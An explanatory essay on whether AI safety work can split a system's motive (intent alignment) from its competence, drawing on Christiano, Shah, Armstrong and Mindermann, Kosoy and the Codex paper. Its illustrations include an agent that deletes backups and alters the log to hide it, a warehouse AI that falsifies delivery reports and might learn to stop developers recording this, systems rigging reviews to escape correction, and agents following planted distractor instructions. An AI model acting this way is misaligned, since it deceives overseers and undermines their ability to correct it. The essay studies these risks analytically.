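# Splitting AI safety from capability work: is the incompetence of an aligned system someone else's problem?

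## What is an aligned but incompetent AI system?

AI safety researchers often define alignment by what an AI system is trying to do. In the best-known short definition, from 2018, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, wrote that a system A is aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers now usually call this intent alignment, because it concerns the system's aim and leaves open whether the system succeeds. To succeed, the system also needs competence. Competence is how well a system achieves what it is trying to do, and it includes the system's knowledge, judgement and reliability.

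Christiano and other researchers treat these as two problems. They assign the first to safety research and expect much of the second to be solved by capability work, the research and engineering that AI companies do anyway to make their systems more competent. This proposal, which we call the split, allows for a system that is fully aligned and also bad at its job.

Christiano models an aligned but incompetent AI system as a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. This assistant is aligned with H but may misread an instruction, not know that an action has a harmful side effect, or not realise that H would mind the side effect. Christiano even allows that the assistant might accidentally build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one. These failures don't make the assistant less aligned, because alignment describes only motives. Learning everything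 about H would make the assistant more useful and less prone to mistakes, but no more aligned.

When an intent-aligned system causes harm through false belief, poor judgement or lack of skill, it makes a well-meaning mistake. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2021) similarly describe such an agent's errors as mistakes made without malice. They also concede that nobody knows how to express mathematically what it means for an AI agent to try to do something. Christiano called his own definition extremely imprecise and hoped that later work would find a more precise concept behind it.

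### Apples and oranges

The phrase "what H wants" has two readings, and Christiano used an example to choose between them. An assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The question is whether the assistant was trying to do what H wants.

On the reading that philosophers call *de re* ("of the thing"), "what H wants" refers to the particular thing H wants, which is oranges. The assistant was trying to buy apples, so it was not trying to do what H wants. On the *de dicto* reading ("of what is said"), the assistant's aim is whatever fits the description "what H wants". The assistant had that aim but was mistaken about what H wanted, so it was trying to do what H wants. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading. The *de re* reading would count every wrong guess about H's tastes as misalignment, leaving little distinction between motive and knowledge.

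An assistant can also satisfy the *de re* reading without satisfying the other. Suppose an assistant has a fixed attachment to oranges and happens to work for H, who likes oranges. It buys the right fruit every week and passes the *de re* test, but if H comes to prefer pears, it will keep buying oranges. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explicitly requires A to have something like a hypothesis about what H wants and to act on it. Wanting the same things as H is not enough. Arbital's *Object-level vs. indirect goals*, an article on an archived reference site about AI alignment, makes a similar distinction between two sorts of goal. "Eat apples" is complete as it stands, whereas "Observe Alice, model what she wants, then do that" is a procedure for finding a goal, and nobody can say what the agent should do under it until the agent has observed Alice.

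An assistant of the *de dicto* kind also has to decide when to ask H a question. Christiano thinks it should weigh how much the choice of fruit matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. It can get this wrong too and still be aligned, for instance if it never asks because it does not understand when it may interrupt.

### Four combinations

If motive and competence are separate properties, a system can have either without the other. Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its shared files. The drive is nearly full, and the office manager tells the agent to clear out whatever nobody needs.

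| | Competent | Incompetent |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | The agent deletes duplicates and stale drafts, keeps the tax records that the law requires, and asks about the one folder it cannot place. | The agent sees a folder that nobody has opened for three years, takes it for rubbish and deletes it. The folder held the signed leases. |
| **Misaligned** | The agent is after a low storage figure, whatever the manager wants. It deletes the backups, which nobody looks at, and alters the log so that nothing seems to be missing. | The agent is after the same low figure and deletes the same backups, but forgets about the log. The manager reads it the next morning and switches the agent off. |

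The agent that lost the leases is aligned but incompetent. The company's loss may well be larger than the loss from the clumsy misaligned agent that the manager caught in a day. More skill would have saved the leases, but it would make the agent that aims only for a low figure dangerous. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) call these two sources of trouble harms from incompetence and harms from misdirected competence.

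The same deletion can belong in either row. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a more extreme version of this case, in which an agent authorized to fix a storage overflow erases the company's production database. If the agent is still trying to fix the overflow, its objective is intact, but one action has gone far beyond what that objective allows. Its objective has changed if it has abandoned the overflow and now aims to destroy data. The command is the same in both cases, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents with deployed AI systems, describes the boundary as "inherently blurred".

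Some evidence suggests that alignment and competence vary separately in real systems. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested terminal agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer through typed commands, by planting extra instructions in their working environment. Some were cues that helped with the user's task, and others were distractors that the user had never asked for. Capability and "task alignment" were only weakly coupled. GPT-5.5 had the highest capability of the agents tested but a comparatively low alignment score, while Claude Opus 4.7 had an alignment score close to its capability. In one task that the paper describes in detail, three leading agents all used the cue, but only Claude Opus 4.7 declined to follow the distractor.

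This is suggestive, but the test measures only behaviour. An agent that follows a distractor may have stopped trying to do what the user asked, or it may have wrongly concluded that the user would want the extra work done. The second agent is aligned by Christiano's definition, but it still loses points on the benchmark.

The table also stops applying below a certain level of ability. Christiano notes that if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with H, it may make no sense to ask whether the two are aligned. A ten-line script that deletes every file older than three years would destroy the leases, as the agent did, but it is neither aligned nor misaligned because it contains no representation of the manager or what the manager wants. Intent alignment therefore requires a minimum of competence, so the two properties are not quite as independent as the four-cell table implies.

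### Broader meanings

Many researchers use "alignment" to mean more than having the right motives. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, an Arbital article that he revised until 2017, defines the subject as how to develop advanced AI "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the problem. He denies that the problem divides into building an advanced AI and then separately causing it to produce good outcomes, although he also compares alignment to pointing a rocket in a particular direction after building it, which suggests a matter of aim alone. He argues that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because making a bridge that stays up is part of building a bridge.

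On this view the lost leases are part of the alignment problem, at least if the agent is advanced enough to be the kind the article covers. Arbital's *Total alignment* describes the extreme case of the same usage. A totally aligned agent can assess the exact value of any well-described outcome, and it captures every distinction between good and bad that people make or ought to make. Such an agent must have full knowledge of what H values, which Christiano counts as competence rather than alignment.

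People at MIRI later began calling the broad target "outcome alignment", in contrast to "intent alignment". A system is intent aligned if its intentions match what people want, and outcome aligned if its effects do. The broad term focuses on results, which are what everyone ultimately cares about. But it cannot separate alignment research from capability work, because almost anything that makes a well-meaning system more skilful also improves its effects. Some people use the term for effects that match what the operator wants, while others use it for effects that match the operator's true goals, which the operator may not yet have worked out.

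A recent benchmark shows how much competence the broader term can include. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses "outcome alignment" for an agent's ability to meet a task's actual requirements when the user has stated only some of them. In its running example, a user whose checkout page keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction will charge customers twice.

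The definition is formal. Each task has a set of true requirements R = {r₁, …, rₙ}, where rᵢ(x) is 1 if the finished work x meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. The outcome is the product

U(x; R) = r₁(x) · r₂(x) · … · rₙ(x),

which equals 1 only when the work meets every requirement. An agent is outcome aligned when it delivers work with U = 1 while the user's stated requirements are still incomplete. Nothing in the formula refers to what the agent was trying to do.

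Liu and colleagues built 64 software engineering and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's code, records and behaviour. Success rates for eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when the opening instruction covered at most two of the requirements than when it covered all five. The measure is strict, because missing one requirement reduces the score to zero, but the loss is still large. In 100 real coding sessions that the team examined, 56% of opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary.

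Most of this looks like incompetence in Christiano's sense. Agents scored 16 to 34 points higher when prompted to treat the instruction as evidence than when prompted to follow it literally, but still well below their scores with the full specification. The better prompt states the right aim explicitly, so the remaining shortfall is more plausibly due to a lack of skill. The failed runs fit that reading. Agents fixed the one instance the user had complained about but missed the rule behind it, or never opened the record that would have settled the question.

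### How the narrow meaning arose

In 2014 MIRI and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, were both looking for a replacement for "Friendly AI", MIRI's older name for its subject. Russell suggested "alignment". It only gradually became clear that they meant different things by it. Russell was referring to the goals of AI systems, and MIRI to good behaviour by whatever means. That December MIRI described a smarter-than-human system as aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Readers have since disagreed about whether "reliably" requires competence. Christiano took the phrase to mean roughly what he meant by alignment, while others thought that an assistant who keeps bringing home the wrong fruit is not reliable. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* did, however, treat alignment as an extra task, requiring theory beyond what is needed to design a misaligned system.

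Christiano first wrote about "AI control", a name taken from the "control problem" in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Some colleagues disliked the name, and in 2017 one of them, at MIRI, proposed "alignment" instead. Christiano understood the new term to cover the gap between what an operator wants and what the operator's AI system wants, and he published his definition in 2018. "Alignment" was slightly narrower than "control", which also includes measures that don't change a system's motives, such as locking it in a secure environment. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he specified "intent alignment" when someone asked him what alignment meant.

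Meanwhile, engineers with other concerns adopted the word "alignment". Jha and colleagues identify a usage they call Task Reliability, in which a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs are less competent than the best possible ones. Under that definition, no system can be both aligned and incompetent. They trace a version of this usage to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper described language models as not aligned with their users because their outputs could be untruthful, toxic or simply unhelpful.

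The definition of alignment affects which research looks worth doing. Jha and colleagues give the example of hallucinations, false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. If alignment means reliability, reducing hallucinations is alignment research. A researcher who defines alignment as preventing AI systems from taking control may consider the same project capability work and even oppose it, on the grounds that it makes a possibly misaligned system more competent without adding any specific safeguard.

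Critics of Christiano's usage worried that problems outside the definition of "alignment" would seem less important just because they were excluded. He had given them some reason to worry by writing that he preferred the narrow definition partly because the broader one included problems he considered less urgent. He later said that he should not have written this, and that research priorities should not be settled by a definition. He still kept the narrow meaning because he thought the problem of motive needed its own word.

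## Why did Paul Christiano and others separate motive from competence?

In *AI alignment landscape* (2019), a short post built around a single slide, Christiano divided the work of "making AI go well" into three parts: making AI aligned, making AI competent, and coping with the impacts of AI. "Aligned" here means intent aligned. The third part covers problems that would remain even if every AI system were both aligned and competent, many of them matters for governments. For example, AI systems might cause harm through their interactions even if each one faithfully serves its own user.

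Christiano attaches an "alignment tax" only to the alignment branch. *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines the term as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. If an aligned coding agent needs a fifth more computing power than an unaligned agent for the same work, the tax is 20%. Christiano sees two ways to deal with it. Developers can pay the tax, which requires persuading them one by one or helping them coordinate. Or researchers can reduce it by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align.

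The tax matters because AI companies compete. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano described a situation that terrifies him, in which an algorithm's outputs are likely to be valuable and also likely to be disastrous, both for reasons he doesn't understand. A company that refuses to use those outputs leaves the profit to a competitor that is willing to use them.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was then writing the *Alignment Newsletter*, pointed out in a comment that competence carries no such tax on the slide. Coping doesn't either, but he attributed that to lack of space. The slide probably shows no tax on competence because customers pay for competence, so nobody needs to persuade a company to make its agent better at finding the right file. A company may need persuading to work on motive, however, if a system with the wrong aim can earn as much as one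 with the right aim. Christiano thinks it often can. He compares such a system to an employee who cares only about getting good performance reviews and does plenty of useful work to get them.

### Two ways to divide the problem

Christiano's map is one of several ways to divide the problem. In a 2018 comment on Christiano's definition of alignment, Shah compared the split between motive and competence with an older approach. Both start from the goal of building AI systems that do what we want.

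Shah called the older approach "definition-optimization". Researchers first define the behaviour they want, and then work out how to obtain it. They usually model the AI system as an expected utility maximiser, an agent that gives every outcome o a score U(o) and picks the action a with the highest average score:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o).

All of the values go into U, and the rest is optimisation. Suppose the company with the nearly full drive writes a U that rewards free space and deducts points for every complaint. This works well enough for ordinary tidying, but an agent that searches hard for high scores will delete the backups, because nobody complains about a missing backup until they need it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Under this approach, researchers have to get the definition almost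 exactly right and also make the optimisation robust, and a failure in either could be catastrophic.

Shah called the split "motivation-competence". He thought this approach left more room for conversation between people and the system, because a helper can ask questions halfway through a job, while questions fit awkwardly into a scheme that begins with a finished definition. He also thought it was easier to apply to systems of modest ability, provided they have the minimum competence that intent alignment requires. Another reason was that researchers had worked with utility maximisers for quite some time and had found many negative results and few positive ones.

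Shah also listed drawbacks of the split. It is imprecise and informal, while the older approach can draw on the mathematics of expected utility. Hardly anyone had worked within the split in 2018, so it wasn't obvious that progress was possible. He also suspected that many researchers would say that any sufficiently intelligent system behaves like a utility maximiser anyway. If they are right, the split doesn't avoid the problem of the backups, because a system that is "trying to help" still has some U, and an error in that U is just as dangerous as before. Shah did not find this argument compelling and later wrote a reply to it.

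Shah later found a partial answer to the complaint about informality in a family of models called assistance games. The agent in these models doesn't know the human's reward function, so it assigns a probability to each candidate. To be useful, it has to gather evidence by interacting with the human. These models precisely describe an agent that is trying to help, but they assume that the human has a fixed reward function and knows it. Real people often don't know what they want. Shah hoped that intent alignment would produce the same good behaviour without that assumption.

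### The case for the split

The case for giving safety research the problem of motive rests on six premises, which Christiano and Shah put forward in different places.

1. Motive contains the most urgent difficulty. Christiano wrote this in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the post that contains his definition and that other writers were still citing in September 2026. Shah agreed.
2. Motive and competence need different techniques. Christiano gave this as an expectation in the same post.
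3. Ordinary AI research already works on competence. The 2019 map implies this by leaving competence untaxed.
4. A well-motivated system will check with people before it takes unusual irreversible actions, and will help with the problems that remain. Shah made the first point in his comment on the map, and both men have argued for the second.
5. People can have good motives without perfect judgement, so a machine might too. This is Shah's argument from 2018.
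6. A small defect of motive makes a system only slightly less safe. Shah proposed this as well, with an idea he borrowed from Christiano.

Christiano's argument for urgency has four steps. If we built powerful AI with our present understanding, there is a good chance that it would not be trying to do what we want. If it were competent enough, its intentions would probably shape the future. We may not understand much more by the time we are able to build it, and we may build it anyway. In this argument, competence matters only because it makes bad motives dangerous. Christiano told Filan that a robot army doesn't kill everyone at random, because something has to keep a long and very specific sequence of actions directed at that result. An ordinary mistake doesn't do that. Shah likewise thought that a system with good motives could certainly blunder but was much less likely to cause human extinction.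 He allowed for an exception that Christiano had also named, in which an unaligned successor system is built by accident.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives this argument more detail. Redwood, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, gives three reasons. More capable systems are more likely to develop the worst form of misalignment, in which they strategically deceive their developers. Companies use them more and give them more access. They are also better at taking power. Redwood then offers rough guesses, which it calls very uncertain, of the risk if a company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. The risk would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover for systems that triple the pace of AI research, 5% for systems that speed it up tenfold, and 25% for systems that fully automate it.

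The two mechanisms about deception and power support the claim that motive is the urgent part. The mechanism about access supports it much less, because a company that gives its agents wide permissions and stops checking their work is exposed to their mistakes as well as their schemes.

Christiano gave Filan an example that shows why training for skill might not repair motive. An AI system runs a warehouse, and its developers train it on reports of how well deliveries went. One day the system falsifies a report. The developers notice, mark this as bad and train on the correction. The system may learn to concentrate on deliveries, or it may learn that the next time it falsifies a report, it must stop the developers from recording the fact. Both lessons fit the data. A more skilful system would carry out either one better, so extra skill doesn't make the good lesson more likely.

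Still, Christiano's phrase "totally different techniques" seems too strong. Shah noted that researchers may need verification, transparency and adversarial training to make sure that a system's alignment is robust, and engineers use the same tools to make systems reliable in general. In 2018 Christiano also thought that factored cognition, a method he favoured for alignment in which AI systems break a hard question into many small ones, was a reasonable way to make them better at philosophy. This overlap doesn't refute the premise, because two problems can differ enough for people to specialise even if they use some of the same techniques.

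The premise about ordinary research is the easiest to believe in general, since few people doubt that companies want better coding agents. It is the hardest to apply to particular kinds of competence. Christiano told Filan that some kinds would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as cooperating well with other AI systems, defusing conflicts before they escalate, or understanding a lot about human psychology. Customers might pay for all of these, but the 2019 map doesn't establish that they will do so early enough. Whether these kinds of competence will arrive without safety researchers needs to be examined separately.

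### Asking first

The case relies heavily on Shah's point about irreversible actions, which is his reason for thinking that reliable skills matter less. If a system checks with us before it does anything drastic, we can catch its errors in time.

But a system has to know when to ask. Suppose the agent that deleted the signed leases thinks a folder is important with probability p. If losing an important folder would do the company 1,000 units of harm and interrupting the manager does 1, the agent should ask whenever 1,000p is greater than 1, or p is above one in a thousand. If it sees that nobody has opened the leases folder for three years and puts p at one in ten thousand, it will delete the folder without asking. Its motive is right and its arithmetic is correct, but its estimate of p is bad, which is a failure of competence.

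However, an agent can know that a deletion is permanent without knowing what the folder is worth, and even a mediocre agent can follow the rule "ask before you delete anything permanently". So the premise may require only a little competence, at least for acts as plain as deletion. Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of the split, doubted that the rule extends to larger decisions. Whether we can undo an action in the sense that matters depends on what we value, and a system that is very unsure of our values could see almost any action as irreversible.

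The other half of the premise is that aligned systems will help with whatever problems are left. Shah expected a well-motivated system to realise easily that it should help us understand our own values. Christiano told Filan that AI systems would eventually do almost all alignment work. He also thought that many dangers of the more distant future were "not our risks to deal with", since they would fall to a civilisation run largely by AI systems. He made an exception for dangers that come before AI systems are competent enough to help much with them. People will have to handle those, whatever the systems' motives.

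### Human helpers and small defects

Shah could imagine a person who was sincerely trying to help him, but not one who knew how to derive the best possible behaviour for his goals, or one who could carry it out. So we know that good motives can exist in a mind with ordinary limits, but we have no example of anyone who has solved definition or optimisation.

This shows that kind assistants can exist, but not that training can produce them. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* contains a reason to doubt that it can. Christiano observes that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet we aren't motivated to maximise it. If evolution made kind assistants possible without optimising for kindness, their existence is weak evidence that engineers who do optimise for it will succeed.

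The claim about small defects relies on Christiano's account of corrigible systems, which are disposed to accept correction and leave people in control. If such a system's motives are slightly off, it will still let its developers find and repair the flaw, and each repair should make it a little more corrigible. Christiano compares this to a broad basin. A system that starts anywhere in the basin will tend to roll towards acceptable behaviour, so engineers don't have to get its motives exactly right at the start. A slightly wrong U in the older approach has no such tendency, and strong optimisation makes its errors worse.

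Shah warned that a lot depends on what "slightly worse" means, and Christiano's example of the employee who wants good performance reviews shows why. Developers who catch this sort of system cheating can judge it over a month instead of a week, and later over several years. Each change removes the problems they have seen so far, but the system still wants the same thing. It can behave almost exactly like a sincere helper for a long time, so its defect looks tiny. The defect becomes fatal when many such systems, which by then do most of the world's work, can rig the reviews permanently and stop humans from ever correcting them. So the premise holds for defects that leave a system willing to accept correction, and developers would need a way to know that theirs was one of those.

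### Three claims

People who argue about the split often conflate three claims. The conceptual claim is that trying to do what someone wants is different from being good at it. The priority claim is that defects of motive matter more than defects of competence. The staffing claim is that safety researchers should work on motive and other people should work on competence.

Someone can accept the conceptual claim without accepting the others. An office manager can agree that the agent that lost her leases meant well and judged badly, yet still decide that bad judgement is her company's worst AI problem and ask one engineer to work on judgement and motive together. Wei Dai took a similar position in 2018. He thought the split might be very useful for breaking a large problem into parts, but denied that it also separated urgent work from less urgent work. His main reason was that moral and philosophical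 mistakes by well-meaning systems, discussed in a later section, seemed to him just as dangerous. Shah said he would support using the split without any implication about urgency, though he suspected it was already too late to remove that implication.

Christiano conceded that a definition should not set priorities, and he regretted having called many of the problems outside his own "much less urgent". He considered softening that sentence but decided it was roughly what he meant, and it is still in the post. He explained that the narrow definition picks out one high-priority problem and leaves out others. He wanted to keep the problems apart so that people could compare them, and he did not think it obvious that alignment deserved higher priority than the problems his definition left out, or than other aspects of safety. In the same exchange he still defended the view that motive is the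 most urgent part, but as a separate judgement that needed its own evidence.

The evidence he gave for priority was a rough calculation. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 years, and that in those scenarios failures of alignment would destroy about 20% of the value of the future. The expected loss is then

1/3 × 20% ≈ 6.7%,

or about 0.3% for each of the 20 years. He guessed that work to guide how society's values change, one of the problems outside his definition, was perhaps ten times less cost-effective. Wei Dai thought the risk that well-motivated AI would corrupt human values was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived on that schedule. The two men could agree on every definition and still disagree about these figures. Christiano said himself that his reasons were quantitative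 and depended heavily on the facts, and that he knew of no simple argument. In 2021 he told Filan that failures of intent alignment made up perhaps half of the total risk in the early transition to AI, which leaves the other half to everything else.

Even if one problem is ten times as important as another, it doesn't follow that everyone should work on it. Wei Dai estimated in 2018 that about 20 people worked full time on AI motivation and nobody worked on the corruption of values. He suggested that a risk ten times smaller should have about a tenth as many people, or two. Christiano thought that ratio was about right. He added that more people might reasonably work on whichever problem was more tractable, and that the next researcher might do more good on the neglected problem even if the other was more urgent overall.

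Shah gives a different argument for specialising, based on comparative advantage. He works on aligning one system with one user because it is a well-defined technical problem that doesn't depend on current politics, and because he is much better at technical research than at policy. He is glad for other people to work on governance. This is a good reason to separate the alignment branch of the 2019 map from the coping branch, but a poor one for separating alignment from competence, since both are technical and the same people could often do either. The case for leaving competence work to others depends mainly on the assumption that AI companies will do it anyway.

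## Can a failure be traced to the goal or to the skill?

The split is useful in practice only if people can tell whether a failure came from the system's motives or its incompetence. The office manager could not tell which from the deleted leases alone, and a longer record of the agent's behaviour would have helped her less than one might expect.

### One ticket, three explanations

Suppose the company also lets an agent book train tickets. Two tickets for the same journey are on sale, one at £50 and one at £80, and they differ only in price. The agent buys the £80 ticket.

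Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, provide a way to write down the possible explanations. Their subject is machines that watch people and try to work out what those people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent. An agent's policy, π, specifies what it does in every situation. Its reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1, and represents what the agent wants. Its planner, p, turns the reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill as well as its biases and blind spots. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

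p(R) = π.

In the terms of the split, R is the motive and p is the competence. An observer sees only π and has to infer both. At least three pairs fit the ticket purchase:

| Reward for the £80 ticket | Reward for the £50 ticket | Planner | What the pair means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | The agent wants the expensive ticket and is good at getting what it wants. |
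| −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | The agent wants to avoid the expensive ticket and gets its choice exactly backwards. |
| 0 | 0 | Buys the £80 ticket whatever the rewards are | The agent wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. |

The agent that wants the expensive ticket needs a new goal, and the agent that gets its choice backwards needs a better planner. Changing the goal can seem to fix the second agent too. If engineers give it a reward of 1 for the £80 ticket, it will start buying the £50 one, and the manager will be satisfied. But once somebody improves its planning, it will buy the £80 ticket.

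Behaviour alone cannot show whether a failure came from an agent's goal or its skill. An observer can always assign a reward of 1 to each action the agent took and 0 to every alternative, then conclude that it is a perfect planner with unusual preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that have not come up, so further observation would add nothing. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this, they choose the planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives.

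This matters for a machine that acts on its guess about what someone wants. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy π the machine might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over all π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)).

If the machine has no information about the person's planner, it cannot rule out losing at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

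### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem when infinitely many curves pass through the same data points, and they usually deal with it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this works here. They measured an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

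Any pair that explains the behaviour already contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a few extra characters, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But each pair in the table also comes from the policy by a very short recipe, such as "reward whatever the policy does". If K is complexity and c is a small constant, then

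K(pair from the table) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c.

All three are therefore among the simplest explanations available.

The manager would probably give a different explanation. She might think the agent wants to save money and usually finds cheap fares, but sometimes reads only the first page of results. To complete this explanation, she has to specify when it reads the second page, which requires extra information.

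For humans, the extra information is considerable. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

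Simplicity also fails to separate a motive from its opposite. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that treats every reward as its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

and two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program. An agent that wants to save money and is fairly good at it is about as simple as one that wants to waste money and is fairly bad at it.

The claims about the table's pairs and the reversed pair have proofs, provided that the programming language is a reasonable one and not, for example, designed to give the sensible explanation a one-character name. The claim that sensible explanations are complex is a conjecture. It is based on the observations that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple method of inferring preferences from behaviour despite a very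 long search. The conjecture may not hold for some machines. For example, "wants to win, and looks ten moves ahead" is a short and sensible description of a chess program. In such a case, simplicity would not count against the sensible explanation, but it still wouldn't distinguish that explanation from its rivals.

People do judge each other's aims and errors every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they have not learned these from observation alone. The manager assumes that nobody wants to pay £30 extra for the same journey, which is safe to assume about a human assistant but less safe about an agent whose developers trained it on a travel site's commissions.

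### When a wrong guess becomes a different goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of alignment, made a related objection to Christiano's definition. Her example was inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Armstrong and Mindermann were studying. The system watches a person act, infers a reward function and pursues it. If its assumptions about human behaviour are bad enough, it will infer an entirely wrong reward function. Kosoy asked whether such a system is still intent aligned, since it is trying to do what the user wants and is only wrong about what that is.

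The tickets show how this could happen. A common assumption in this field is that people are "noisily rational", which means that they choose an action a with probability proportional to exp(β · R(a)), where β measures how closely they follow their preferences. Suppose the manager books in a hurry and has bought the £80 ticket on nine trips out of ten, although she would rather have paid less. The system reasons that

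exp(β · (R(£80) − R(£50))) = 9, so R(£80) − R(£50) = ln 9 / β ≈ 2.2 / β.

The difference is positive, so the system infers that she prefers the expensive ticket. More records of the same habit will make it more confident, because its model allows for random slips but not habitual ones.

On the *de dicto* reading, this system is like the assistant who bought apples for someone who preferred oranges. But that assistant was mostly right about its employer and had one false belief. Kosoy's system could be wrong about everything, in which case it would behave exactly like a system built to waste money. She saw no clear line between being wrong about what the user wants and optimising something unrelated to it. She concluded that intent alignment seems to depend on both the algorithm and how we interpret it.

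Wei Dai had raised much the same difficulty with Christiano. He thought some errors about a user's values must be so severe that we would no longer describe the system as trying to do what the user wants, but he did not know which ones. He asked for a formal definition and suggested one based on how much of the universe's achievable value a system would realise with unlimited computing power. Christiano rejected this because many things unrelated to alignment affect how much value we realise, such as whether someone accidentally destroys the world in a physics experiment. He also thought there might be no binary line between success and failure.

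A distinction can be useful even if its boundary is blurred, but Kosoy's example is harder than an ordinary borderline case because two descriptions fit the same program. We can say that it pursues the manager's reward using a bad estimate, or that it pursues the estimate itself. The better description seems to depend on whether the system keeps revising the estimate. If it infers a reward function once and never revises it, that function is its goal. If it keeps revising the function, it is more natural to say that its goal is still to satisfy the manager.

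### Tests that go beyond watching

This suggests that we can answer Kosoy by intervening instead of only watching. The manager can show the ticket agent the £50 fare. If the agent had missed that fare, it should now buy the £50 ticket. If it thought she liked expensive tickets, she can tell it that she doesn't. An agent that wants the £80 ticket for its own sake has no reason to change after either step, unless it expects a penalty for refusing.

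She can do the same with the system that inferred her tastes, by telling it that she bought those tickets by mistake. Its estimate should move towards the cheaper ticket if it treats her statement as evidence, but won't change if it has stored the estimate as a goal.

A third possibility is that the system listens to her complaint but cannot represent a habitual mistake, so it treats the complaint as noise and hardly changes its estimate. It is still trying to please her in a sense, but she cannot correct it. Kosoy's objection mostly holds in this case, because for practical purposes the system has the wrong goal.

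These tests get around the theorem only if we add assumptions. A complete policy includes the agent's reaction to every test, so an observer can always build another table of pairs that explains those reactions too. The ticket agent might want the £80 ticket until someone mentions the £50 one, and then want the £50 one. We reject this explanation because we assume that goals don't usually change when someone points out another option. We also assume that an agent that can do something in one setting can usually do it in a very similar one. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but they are modest, and most engineers would accept them.

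Researchers also have evidence about AI systems that they rarely have about people. Besides observing what a system does, they can retrain a copy, examine its internal activity, and look up what its developers rewarded. This evidence still needs interpretation, but it leaves fewer plausible explanations for a failure.

### Buggy code

An early attempt at such a test appears in an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs by continuing the text it receives. It was unclear how far such a model has intentions, so the test uses two capabilities instead. A model that outputs B when the user would prefer A counts as intent misaligned if it can both output A and distinguish situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B.

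A model counts as capable of a task even if the ability is hidden, as long as researchers can bring it out by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning the model on much less data than its original training used, or by some other technique that doesn't add a new ability. This definition is meant to rule out innocent explanations for failure. If the model could have written better code and could have known that the user wanted it, neither lack of skill nor ignorance of the user's wishes explains the bad code.

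The researchers used 158 programming problems, each with a description and a set of automatic checks. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. Before asking Codex to solve each problem, they showed it three worked examples, which were either all correct or all subtly buggy. In some runs, they also told it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

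Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. Telling it to write correct code helped a little but didn't close the gap, which grew with model size. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than it was capable of. The appendix to "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" attributes this to what the model had learned to do. It is more natural to describe Codex as "trying" to continue a text the way such texts usually continue than as trying to help, and buggy code is usually followed by more buggy code.

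The growth with size is the most interesting finding, because one would expect a plain lack of skill to shrink in larger models. But it doesn't settle the question, since larger models may also be better at picking up a pattern from three examples. The argument is also incomplete because the researchers didn't show that Codex could tell when a user wanted correct code. They assumed that fine-tuning could easily teach it to detect the instruction.

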